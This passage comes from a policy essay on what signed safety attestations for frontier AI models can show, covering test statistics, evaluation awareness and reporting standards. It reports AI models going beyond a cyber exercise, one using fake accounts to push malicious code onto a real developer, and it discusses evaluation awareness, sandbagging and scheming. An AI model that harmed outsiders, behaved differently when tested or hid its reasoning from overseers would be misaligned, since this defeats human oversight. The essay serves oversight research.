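Read literally, the definition also sets no upper limit on risk. If Model M's expected benefits were $200 billion, it would pass even with almost a 10% yearly chance of causing the $2 trillion catastrophe. A separate part of the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a risk could be large without being imminent.

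The second problem is that a developer could pass while leaving out a cheap safeguard. Hand later suggested, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), comparing the burden of a precaution with the expected harm if nobody takes it. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would cut the yearly chance of the $2 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. It would prevent $2 billion of expected damage, so it is plainly justified under Hand's test. The bill's definition would not require it if the model's benefits already outweighed the risk.

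There is still a decent case for weighing benefits. No useful model carries zero risk, and one that helps attackers find software flaws may help defenders find them too. Drug regulators also approve medicines with serious side effects when the benefits are large enough, although they have clinical trials that measure both. Similarly, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes how the company aims to ensure that the benefits of its models outweigh their harms for the world at large.

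The comparison is a sensible question for a well-staffed regulator, but a single executive would need knowledge that nobody has to sign a statement answering it. The executive could honestly sign a list of estimates and assumptions, with a judgement based on them, and others could then dispute the numbers.

### Flexible standards and who writes them

The best argument for letting developers define adequacy is that nobody else can yet do it well. Ziosi and colleagues defend California's approach partly because it generates evidence for later rules. A detailed testing rule might also go out of date quickly. If a law made Model M's 300 attempts the national standard, developers might keep running them long after better methods appeared.

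Critics overstate their case a little when they reply that a signatory cannot fail a standard it writes itself. ARI argues that if companies define safety on their own terms, there are no standards at all. But companies can and do break specific promises in their own rules. The SaferAI researchers report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results.

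The objection is much stronger when the developer can also rewrite its own commitments. Anthropic's first framework committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The company dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's main justification as a collective action problem, in which the overall danger depends on every frontier developer. The reason may be sound, and Anthropic gave it openly. But a statement that the company complied with its framework would mean something different after the change, even if worded identically. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a significant change, which would help readers notice the change but would not prevent it.

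A regulator could define adequate testing instead of the developer, but Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its standards is constantly open to influence from the most technically capable party, usually the company it regulates. Public consultation and a stated reason for each change reduce that risk, but they take time.

A regulator could let each developer choose its test methods but still fix the size of hazard that the tests must be able to detect in the released version. The regulator would sometimes set the wrong threshold and have to revise it. But Model M's developer could then fail to meet the threshold, and its chief technology officer would know before signing whether it had.

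## What test results can show about a model

Model M failed at the dangerous task in all 300 attempts. To conclude from this that Model M is safe, a reader has to add five premises, and the test log supports none of them:

- The tests resembled real use, including use by people who mean harm.
- Elicitation was strong enough to bring out nearly everything the model can do.
- The model behaved in the tests as it would behave outside them.
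- The developer released the same model that it tested.
- The developer's list of hazards was complete.

If a signatory is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all five are true is 59%. If any of them is false, the 300 attempts are much weaker evidence of safety.

The log also contains only what the evaluators noticed. They can easily see whether a model completed a task with a clear end point, but they may miss cheating or other actions outside the task. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests and checked the monitor against cases people identified by hand. The institute still treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

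### What 300 clean attempts rule out

Suppose that all five premises hold and that the attempts are independent, like tosses of one coin. If Model M succeeds at the task with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it fails all 300 times is (1 − p)^300. At p = 1%, that chance is about 5%. A model with a higher success rate would fail all 300 times less often than that, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the success rate. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this bound, which here gives 3/300, or 1%.

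The record is compatible with a true rate of zero, but also with a rate of about 1%, at which 100,000 attempts by users would produce about 1,000 successes. To support a claim that Model M succeeds less than once in a million attempts, the developer would need about 3 million attempts with no successes, 10,000 times as many as its evaluators made.

Aircraft software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that testing cannot establish failure rates as low as such software needs, which can be one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* and gave a rule of thumb. Someone who starts with no strong expectation and then watches a system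 run for a certain time without failure can give it roughly even odds of running that long again without failure. By the same reasoning, Model M's clean record suggests roughly even odds that the next 300 attempts will also be clean.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If one attempt takes ten minutes, 3 million attempts would take a single copy 57 years, but 1,000 copies would finish in three weeks. A large developer could probably afford this for a task that a computer can both set and mark, but independence is a bigger obstacle than time or money.

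The 300 attempts share a model, a team of testers and probably many of the same prompts. Suppose the evaluators wrote ten prompts and ran each one 30 times. If each prompt works either nearly always or almost never, the 300 attempts amount to only ten trials, and the upper bound on the share of prompts that work rises from 1% to 26%. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that responses within one test setting are not fully independent and that tasks may come in clusters.

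Attackers also change a prompt until it works, rather than picking prompts at random. They then reuse the working prompt and perhaps post it online. A weakness that only one prompt in 100,000 exposes would be minor if users found it only by chance, but it is no longer minor once somebody has published that prompt.

The statistics help least when a single cause affects every attempt. If Model M recognised the test and held back, it would have done so in all 300 attempts, and it would do the same in 3 million. More attempts reduce only the uncertainty that comes from chance.

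### Whether tests resemble real use

In mid-2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, an exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI had left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, which a human rejected.

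Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment as severe as the model showed in AISI's exercise (misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend). This should concern anyone who signs an attestation based on a developer's own tests. The lesson is limited, however, because the exercise did not reflect commercial use. It ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic applies to its generally released models.

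In biology, a more basic worry is that testers usually question the model without watching anyone use its answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in a real laboratory, of whether AI models help beginners. Of 153 people with little laboratory experience, a random 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

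Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which is not a significant difference. A developer could not use this null result as proof that AI does not help beginners make viruses. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters and also with AI multiplying it by 2.6.

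The interval is so wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results in the trial suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

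The trial is good evidence against a very large effect. In mid-2025, access to frontier models did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, even though the same models had scored very well on written biology tests. But a signatory could use the result only as evidence against effects much larger than a doubling, and only for those models and that kind of user.

The trial's results also dated quickly. The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper came out the following February. Hong and colleagues noted that by then, newer models with special training in biology made significantly fewer errors in work such as analysing genetic sequences, where the models in the trial had often been wrong. They also expected beginners' ability to get help from AI to change, and warned that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. An officer who relied on the trial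 to sign a statement about a model released in late 2026 would be citing sound research on older models.

### Elicitation, versions and missing hazards

The trial also shows how hard it is to bring out what a model can do. All participants had four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. More skilled users might have got much more help from the models.

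Professional testers have a different problem: too little time. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release to assess how well the model could do AI research. METR ran a small number of its own tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. This may have been enough for METR's intended preliminary assessment, but it would be weak evidence for a claim about the most that a determined group could get the model to do in a year.

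The tested model may not be the released one, and the gap between testing and release can be long. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The observations that METR published that day dated from 23 September, nearly seven weeks earlier, and concerned an early snapshot of the model. By comparison, Model M's developer fine-tuned its model for only two weeks. METR stated the date and the snapshot, so readers can allow for the gap.

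Test results also depend on which safeguards are on during testing. Anthropic releases the same underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with stronger safeguards on Fable. Testing the model without safeguards probably overstates what an ordinary Fable user can get from it, while testing with all of them on understates what a Mythos customer, or anyone who bypasses the safeguards, can get. If an attestation names only "the model", a regulator cannot tell from it which configuration the evaluators tested.

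Results from 300 attempts at one dangerous task are no evidence about any other task, and no experiment can show that a list of hazards is complete. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors cover theft of the model and wider social effects as well as misuse and unintended behaviour, and they note that a model can cause harm without leaving the company. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* at least makes the assumption of completeness explicit. Its argument about misaligned models includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a separate claim, which critics can dispute. AISI's exercise shows why that matters. The institute set out to measure hacking ability, but the alarming result was how the model treated outsiders.

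### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model detects it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known precedent. Their software detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them, although in that case engineers had written the software to do this.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters more in some tests than in others. AISI distinguishes between testing what a model can do and testing whether it will misbehave when it has the chance, and considers the second kind much harder. Model M's evaluators tested what it could do, so awareness would spoil their result only if the model deliberately performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In a test of conduct, a model that knows it is being tested can pass by behaving well until the test ends.

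AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the research paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on this work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

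Other figures from 2026 are lower, largely because researchers counted different things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives one for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Another comes from Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, which cheema (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, examines in detail in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

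| Where researchers looked | What they counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, one AISI test before release | Runs in which the model considered whether it was in an evaluation | 96% | 凤凰网 |
| Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's automated audit | Transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a choice | 43% | cheema |
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic's main set of behaviour tests | Transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test | About 29% | Institute for Security and Technology |
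| Claude Opus 4.7, one alignment test | Transcripts in which the model put its awareness into words | About 9% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| A standard set of programming problems | Problems with internal signs that the model recognised a test | About 26% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | The same internal signs | 16% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Real conversations whose users had opted in | The same internal signs | Under 1% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |

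The 96% is less informative than the last three rows of the table. A model can consider whether it is in a test, decide that it is not, and carry on. A cautious model might also wonder whether it is being tested when it talks to real users, and the table gives no comparable figure for those conversations. For the last three rows, which do include that comparison, Anthropic's researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal states into text. They found signs of test recognition far more often in tests than in real conversations, so the model was picking up on something that distinguishes the two.

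This still leaves open whether recognition changes behaviour. The 43% figure comes closest to answering that. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. The figure is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, meaning that the readings linked the model's awareness to a concrete choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, both earlier models. But as cheema complains, Anthropic reported hardly anything about how, or how much, awareness changed the model's behaviour, so a regulator cannot tell whether to adjust the test results up or down.

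The best causal evidence that awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour comes from an experiment by OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, which Vishwarupe and colleagues review. After OpenAI trained models not to scheme, they took fewer covert actions in tests, but the training also made them more aware of their situation. Covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test and fell when they introduced such reasoning. At least part of the improvement therefore depended on the models' awareness of the test.

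Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the cybersecurity incident in simulations, where Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation and so could not be hurt. This belief does not excuse the model, because its justifications were invalid and it frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, if the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

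Experts disagree about what the same test results mean. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes an Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict behaviour in the real world. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better in such tests because their training has improved or because they are aware of being tested. Both explanations could be true, and the two organisations have far more data than any regulator who has to read an attestation.

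None of these figures shows a model deliberately failing a dangerous task like Model M's. They give more reason to doubt tests of conduct than tests of capability. A clean conduct result from a late-2026 frontier model is weak evidence unless the testers also looked for awareness of being tested and measured its effect. A developer that cites a clean capability test should at least state whether anyone checked for sandbagging.

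### Narrowing the claim to fit the test

*The Evaluation Differential*, from May 2026, proposes that developers respond by making smaller claims. Its central quantity, the differential, is the rate of some behaviour in tests minus the rate in realistic use. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of test runs and its developer claims it will scheme in less than 10% of real cases. If other evidence indicates that testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the differential is −20 points and the real rate is 25%, which is above the developer's limit even though the test rate was below it.

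The paper includes a short proof that an average score cannot show whether a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. One model might always show some behaviour in tests and never in real use, while another shows it half the time in both. If evaluators run equal numbers of trials in the two settings and report one average, both models score 50%, however many trials they run.

When a model behaves differently in testing than in real use, the effect on a safety claim depends on the kind of claim. A claim that the model can do something still holds, because the testers saw it happen. A claim about how often it happens in real use becomes weaker, though knowing the direction of the difference can still give an upper or lower bound. A claim that the rate stays below a limit must be withdrawn if the difference is large enough to push the real rate over the limit. If nobody can estimate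 the difference, the claim counts as undetermined, and the auditor has to state what evidence would settle it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues turn this into an audit procedure called TRACE. The auditor first writes down the exact claim, the model version and the intended use. The auditor then builds two sets of conditions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and checks with independent raters how easily people can tell them apart. Next, the auditor gathers any signs that the model recognises tests and runs the same tasks under both sets of conditions, removing suspicious cues one at a time to see which change the model's behaviour. Finally, the auditor reports the original claim alongside the narrower one.

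The original claim is that Model M "was adequately evaluated for catastrophic risk". A narrower claim might be that a named version of the model failed one dangerous task 300 times, on a given date and in a described test setting, and that nobody has measured whether it would also fail for a user who did not appear to be testing it. The chief technology officer could honestly sign the narrower claim, and a regulator would learn more from it, including what to ask for next.

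The procedure has serious limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Auditors may be unable to construct a realistic setting, particularly for a task that exists only as a test, and the model may detect cues that human raters miss. The results apply only to the version tested. Developers who know which cues auditors look for can train a model to behave well only when those cues are present. Vishwarupe and colleagues applied their method only to three incidents that AI companies had already described publicly, so it still needs to be tested on new data from a frontier developer.

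They regard who defines realistic use as the central problem of governance. If the developer alone decides, it can pick conditions that suit it, and the audit is only for show. Deciding would be especially difficult for Model M, because the use that matters is an attacker's, and nobody has a representative sample of attackers. I expect many claims about catastrophic misuse would end up as undetermined, which would be awkward for the developer but more accurate than attesting that the model was adequately evaluated.

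### Where test evidence is strong

Test results are much more reliable when they show that a danger exists. If Model M had succeeded once in 300 attempts, the evaluators would have known that it could do the task under those conditions, without assuming perfect elicitation or a complete list of hazards. The nine runs in AISI's exercise were evidence of this kind. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning suggests that it thought it was in a simulation. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after such incidents in cybersecurity tests.

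Clean results can rule out common faults too. If Model M really succeeded once in every 20 attempts on average, and the attempts were independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be about one in five million. Many faults in ordinary products are at least that common, and a few hundred good tests would find them. Catastrophic risk is harder to test for because much rarer successes matter.

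Testers can also strengthen the evidence from a clean result by making the test harsher than real use. They can remove the model's safeguards, give it expert help and better tools, and break the task into easier steps. If Model M still could not manage the early steps, a member of the public with the ordinary version would be unlikely to complete the whole task. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning, provided that the test conditions make the dangerous behaviour more likely than real use would.

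Finally, different kinds of evidence can support each other. Suppose three methods would each miss a certain hazard 20% of the time. If they miss it for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%, but if they share one blind spot, it could still be 20%. Butler and Finelli raised the same problem about aircraft systems that run several separately written programs side by side, since nobody could show that the programs would fail as independently as the calculations required.

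METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 drew on benchmarks, staff answers, past trends and its own tests, which together give better evidence than any one alone. But since much of the material came from Anthropic, a mistake there could have affected several of these sources at once. Model M's developer could add more evidence by having an outside team attack the final version with its own methods, and by running a trial with human users, than by having its own evaluators repeat their test another 300 times.

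## The evidence an attestation should cite

A regulator cannot learn from the signed statement about Model M which version the evaluators tested, how they tested it or what the results were. US law already requires more information from the makers of ordinary consumer goods.

The product safety statute, quoted in the Federal Register (2011), requires importers and domestic manufacturers to certify that a product complies with every safety rule that applies to it, and to name each rule. They must base the certificate on a test of each product or on a reasonable testing programme. The current federal regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces as it stood in July 2026, also requires the certificate to give the most recent date and place of testing and the contact details of any laboratory whose tests it relies on, so an inspector who doubts the certificate can contact the laboratory.

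According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's guide *General Certificate of Conformity*, the maker of a general-use product may do the testing itself. An outside laboratory that the commission accepts must test children's products. These certificates can be short because the safety rule usually sets out how to test the product. No such rule exists for Model M's dangerous task, so an attestation has to describe the test.

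### New York's cybersecurity certificate

New York's Department of Financial Services requires the banks and insurers it regulates to file a statement every April about their compliance with its cybersecurity rules. Its *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) sets out this requirement in section 500.17. A company can certify that it materially complied in the previous calendar year if it has data and documents sufficient to demonstrate this. Otherwise it must acknowledge that it did not comply, identify every section it failed to meet, describe how far it fell short, and either give a timetable for fixes or confirm that it has finished them. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign, and the company must keep the supporting records for five years in case inspectors ask for them.

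Before the 2023 amendment, the rule provided only for a certification that the company was in compliance. In 2020 Residential Mortgage Services certified that it had complied throughout 2019. Early that year, one of its employees had fallen for a phishing email and approved four login requests that she had not made, which let an intruder into her mailbox. According to Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments* (2021), the company only blocked the intruder. It did not check whether the mailbox held customers' private data, and it did not notify NYDFS.

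Jones Day's *New York Department of Financial Services Imposes Penalty and Consent Order* (2021) reports that the company's chief information security officer gave that certification. NYDFS learned of the breach through a routine examination, not from the certification. It concluded that the certification was inaccurate and that the company had also lacked a comprehensive risk assessment. In March 2021 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million. The penalty covered several violations, so the order does not show how much of it was for the inaccurate certification.

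Two features of the current New York rule would work well for AI. If the head of evaluations had to sign alongside the chief technology officer, the objection at Model M's developer would be less likely to get lost before it reached senior management. The developer could also file an acknowledgement on release day that it had not tested the released version, with a date by which it would. This second feature would need an adjustment, because New York lets a company keep operating while it repairs its defences. For a model that might help someone cause mass casualties, the regulator would also have to decide whether to delay the release until the developer has corrected the shortfall.

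### The STREAM reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is probably the fullest published list of what to report about a dangerous-capability test. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests (fixed sets of questions or tasks) of a model's chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A developer's report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

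STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a developer could run a useless test, describe it perfectly and get full marks. But the description would give readers what they need to see that the test was useless.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who helped write STREAM, applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were each met, fully or in part, by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing the elicitation in full, and stating what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. The reports came out before STREAM, and newer ones may well do better, but these three were among the most detailed of their time.

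An attestation that cites a STREAM report can be much shorter than the report. The attestation also needs to cover hazards outside chemistry and biology, and a few matters that concern the signature more than the test.

### Version, hazards and pass mark

A name like "Model M" could refer to any of dozens of snapshots that a developer saves during training. The attestation should identify the tested snapshot by its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Changing even one weight changes the hash, so an investigator with access to the released model can check whether it is the one the evaluators tested. The hash does not cover safeguards that run outside the model, so the attestation has to list those separately.

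The attestation should next list the hazards the developer tested for and the ones it skipped. The chief technology officer's sentence refers to "catastrophic risk", but the evaluators tested the model on only one task. If the officer had to add that nobody had tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks or evade human control, a regulator would see the gap at once. The developer should also explain why it skipped any hazard that its own framework covers.

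A generic list is not much use either. In August 2026 Order Express, a small money transmitter, agreed to pay $250,000 after NYDFS found that its risk assessment had not considered threats specific to the company or whether its existing controls were adequate. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) mentions no charge over a false certificate, so the assessment itself was the problem. STREAM similarly recommends that developers specify the kind of attacker, the route to harm and the abilities that would help. One of its sample texts describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000.

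The third entry is the pass mark and the date the developer set it. If Model M had succeeded on attempt 212, the evaluators might have blocked the release, or they might have decided that the success was a fluke or that the prompt had given too much away. The 300 failures would be stronger evidence if the evaluators had written down beforehand that a single success would block the release, and had given that rule to someone outside the company, because the test could then really have gone against the developer.

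A pass mark may also provide strong evidence in only one direction. In one of STREAM's sample texts, a score below the 60% that science undergraduates achieve is strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that it has them, and the developer has to test further.

### Elicitation and full results

Records of elicitation help a reader judge how much more a determined user could get out of the model. STREAM asks for the prompts, the tools, the number of tries and the limits on computing time, along with any attempts to get around safeguards.

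The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how evaluators tested the hacking ability of a model from the company Reflection. They used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and judged its ability "competent but clearly bounded". The report also discloses that nobody had tuned the harness, the software through which the model uses its tools, for cybersecurity work. Without that disclosure, readers could easily have mistaken the result for the model's maximum ability. They should treat it as a minimum, because an attacker might well do that tuning.

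Full results cover every attempt, including those that crashed, and every test, including the unflattering ones. The failure count alone doesn't show how close Model M came to succeeding. If it completed seven of the task's eight steps in 40 of its attempts, a small improvement might be enough for success. The same 300 failures would be far more reassuring if it never got past the second step. Under STREAM, developers should report whichever statistics best represent the results. These will usually include the best score as well as the average, since one dangerous answer can do harm even if the others are poor.

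Seemingly trivial details of a test's format can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 got 59% on a test of practical virology, the same as its predecessor, o1. Reed and colleagues explain that OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer. After OpenAI's report came out, the test's designers published their recommended format, which requires the model to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. An officer who accurately quoted the first pair of scores to show that o3 was no better at virology would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

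### Reasons for release and safety cases

An attestation should explain how the developer got from the test results to the decision to release, because the results alone don't settle that decision. STREAM calls for an account of how much each test contributed to the conclusion and how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. The Beam report rates the risk of loss of control as "Limited", a judgement that also takes into account the setting in which people use the model and the oversight around it. This is reasonable, but a developer that relies on oversight to justify a release should also provide evidence about that oversight.

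A safety case is the most thorough way to set out this reasoning. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to nuclear energy and other safety-critical industries. The writer starts with the conclusion, breaks it into the smaller claims that must be true for it to hold, and keeps breaking those down until each one can be supported directly by evidence.

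For Model M, the top claim might be that releasing the model will not significantly help anyone carry out the dangerous task. One claim beneath it would be that the model cannot do the task. That claim depends on the 300 failures, on the quality of the elicitation, and on the released model being no more capable than the tested one. The test log supports the first, but there is no evidence for the third because nobody tested the released version. Readers could see this gap in a safety case, but not in a statement that the model was "adequately" evaluated.

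One weakness of safety cases is that their writers usually want to reach the conclusion. Kierans and colleagues cite research on how Japan governed nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the system encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance procedures continued. A well-constructed safety case can have the same effect if its writer leaves out an inconvenient part of the argument. This is one reason to include outsiders' findings and staff objections in the attestation too.

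### Outside testers and written dissent

The attestation should record what outside testers had access to, how long they had and what they concluded, because their names alone are nearly worthless as evidence. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information. A good entry would therefore state whether the testers were free to publish without the company's consent, and whether they agree with the company's summary of their work. A reader could then infer that someone with less at stake had examined the model, and roughly how thoroughly. If no outsider tested Model M, a short sentence stating that is still worth including.

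Developers will probably be least willing to include written dissent. Including the evaluator's objection in the signed document would show that the signatory knew of the dispute, though it would not settle whether 300 attempts were enough. STREAM also has a criterion under which developers describe any notable disagreement over how to interpret the results.

A duty to report dissent could backfire if it leads managers to discourage staff from putting objections in writing. The developer could reduce that risk by routinely asking every evaluator for a written view and by leaving names out when the attestation reports objections. A missing view would then be unusual, and an investigator could ask about it.

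### Changes and expiry

If the developer has changed the model since the tests, the attestation should describe the changes and estimate their effect. For full marks under STREAM, a developer that tested only an earlier version has to estimate how much that version's abilities differ from those of the released one. McCaslin and colleagues accept rough methods, such as running both versions on the same benchmark or describing the amount of further training. Such an estimate supports a weaker inference than a fresh test, but Model M's developer could have produced one in a day or so. The same entry should cover safeguards that the developer has removed and tools that it has added, because the hash of the weights would not reveal either.

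Every attestation also needs an end date. New York's certificate covers only the previous calendar year, but a statement about a model on sale now also has to cover the future. Users often find ways to improve a model's performance after release, so STREAM asks developers to predict how performance might improve over the next three to six months, or over 12 to 24 months if they plan to publish the weights. That period would be a natural lifetime for an attestation, with earlier expiry if the developer retrains the model or loosens its safeguards. Expiry achieves much less for a model with published weights, because the developer cannot withdraw the model along with the statement.

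### Proof from secure hardware

Most of these entries depend on the developer's honesty. Computer scientists at the University of Cambridge have shown how to remove some of that dependence. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a trusted execution environment, a sealed and encrypted compartment inside a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into or alter. (In this field an "attestation" is a record signed by a chip, not by a person.)

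First, the sealed compartment loads software that anyone can inspect, and the chip signs a record of exactly what the compartment loaded. After the developer and the auditor check that record, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the auditor sends in the test program and the questions, so neither side sees the other's secrets. The compartment runs the test and produces a single result. The chip then signs a record that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions, and this record goes into a public log. Users can later get similar proof that an answer came from the model with that hash.

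With this system, Model M's developer could not have passed off the fine-tuned model as the tested one, because the hashes would differ. It would also catch an accidental mix-up between versions.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, a tiny model by frontier standards, and the researchers still had to compress it. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80. The uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip cost $0.12 and ran about 100 times faster. The researchers expect secure graphics chips to reduce the extra cost to perhaps a factor of five. In 2025, though, that technology did not work across several chips at once, which the largest models require.

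Compression causes another problem because it produces a different model. The chip can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the original 58.9%. Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the secure hardware, which for the prototype was Amazon.

Even perfect hardware cannot show that the test was a good one. If Model M's evaluators had used ten careless prompts, the chip would still have signed an accurate record of them. It cannot detect a hazard the test left out or a model that deliberately underperforms. A developer could also try several tests in private and then run only the most flattering one in the sealed compartment. The method suits fixed lists of questions much better than skilled testers who change their approach as they go, which is often how people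 discover what a model can do. Hardware proof belongs in an attestation as support for the entries on version and results, but it adds almost nothing to the entries on hazards, elicitation or the decision to release.

### Keeping secrets without hiding evidence

Some of this evidence would be dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how testers got around a model's safeguards shows others how to do the same, and a biology test may contain information that helps someone make a weapon. Publishing the questions can also spoil a test, since later models may be trained on the answers. Developers also have ordinary trade secrets to protect.

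STREAM proposes that the developer leave sensitive details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. A developer can also black out parts of a sample question and still convey how hard it is. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to outsiders. They suggest that a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

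A safety attestation could have three layers. The signed statement would be public. A confidential annex for the regulator would contain the prompts, the elicitation methods and the full text of any objection. The raw logs would stay with the developer, which would have to keep them for a fixed period and produce them on request, as New York requires of banks. California's SB 53 already requires part of this for the documents developers publish. Developers may redact material for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted original for five years.

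A developer could use "security" as an excuse to leave out embarrassing evidence. For example, the technical details of the evaluator's objection might belong in the annex, but publishing the fact that the evaluator objected, and the general reason, would not help an attacker. The developer should also publish a hash of the annex on the day it signs the attestation. Outsiders could not work out the contents from the hash, but nobody could rewrite the annex after an accident without being detected.

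### The Model M statement, rewritten

Suppose the records show that two evaluators spent four days on the test, wrote ten prompts and ran each one 30 times with the safeguards off. The model never got past the fourth of eight steps. The evaluator who objected thought that ten prompts were too few. The original statement, that Model M "was adequately evaluated for catastrophic risk", is on the left, divided by what each part covers. The text on the right, read from top to bottom, is a replacement statement that the chief technology officer could have signed on the same day.

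| Item | Original | Bounded statement |
|---|---|---|
| Version | "Model M" | This statement covers build 7 of Model M, with the weights whose hash appears in Annex A. |
| Hazards | "catastrophic risk" | We tested one dangerous task, which Annex B describes. We did not test for cyberattacks or loss of human control. |
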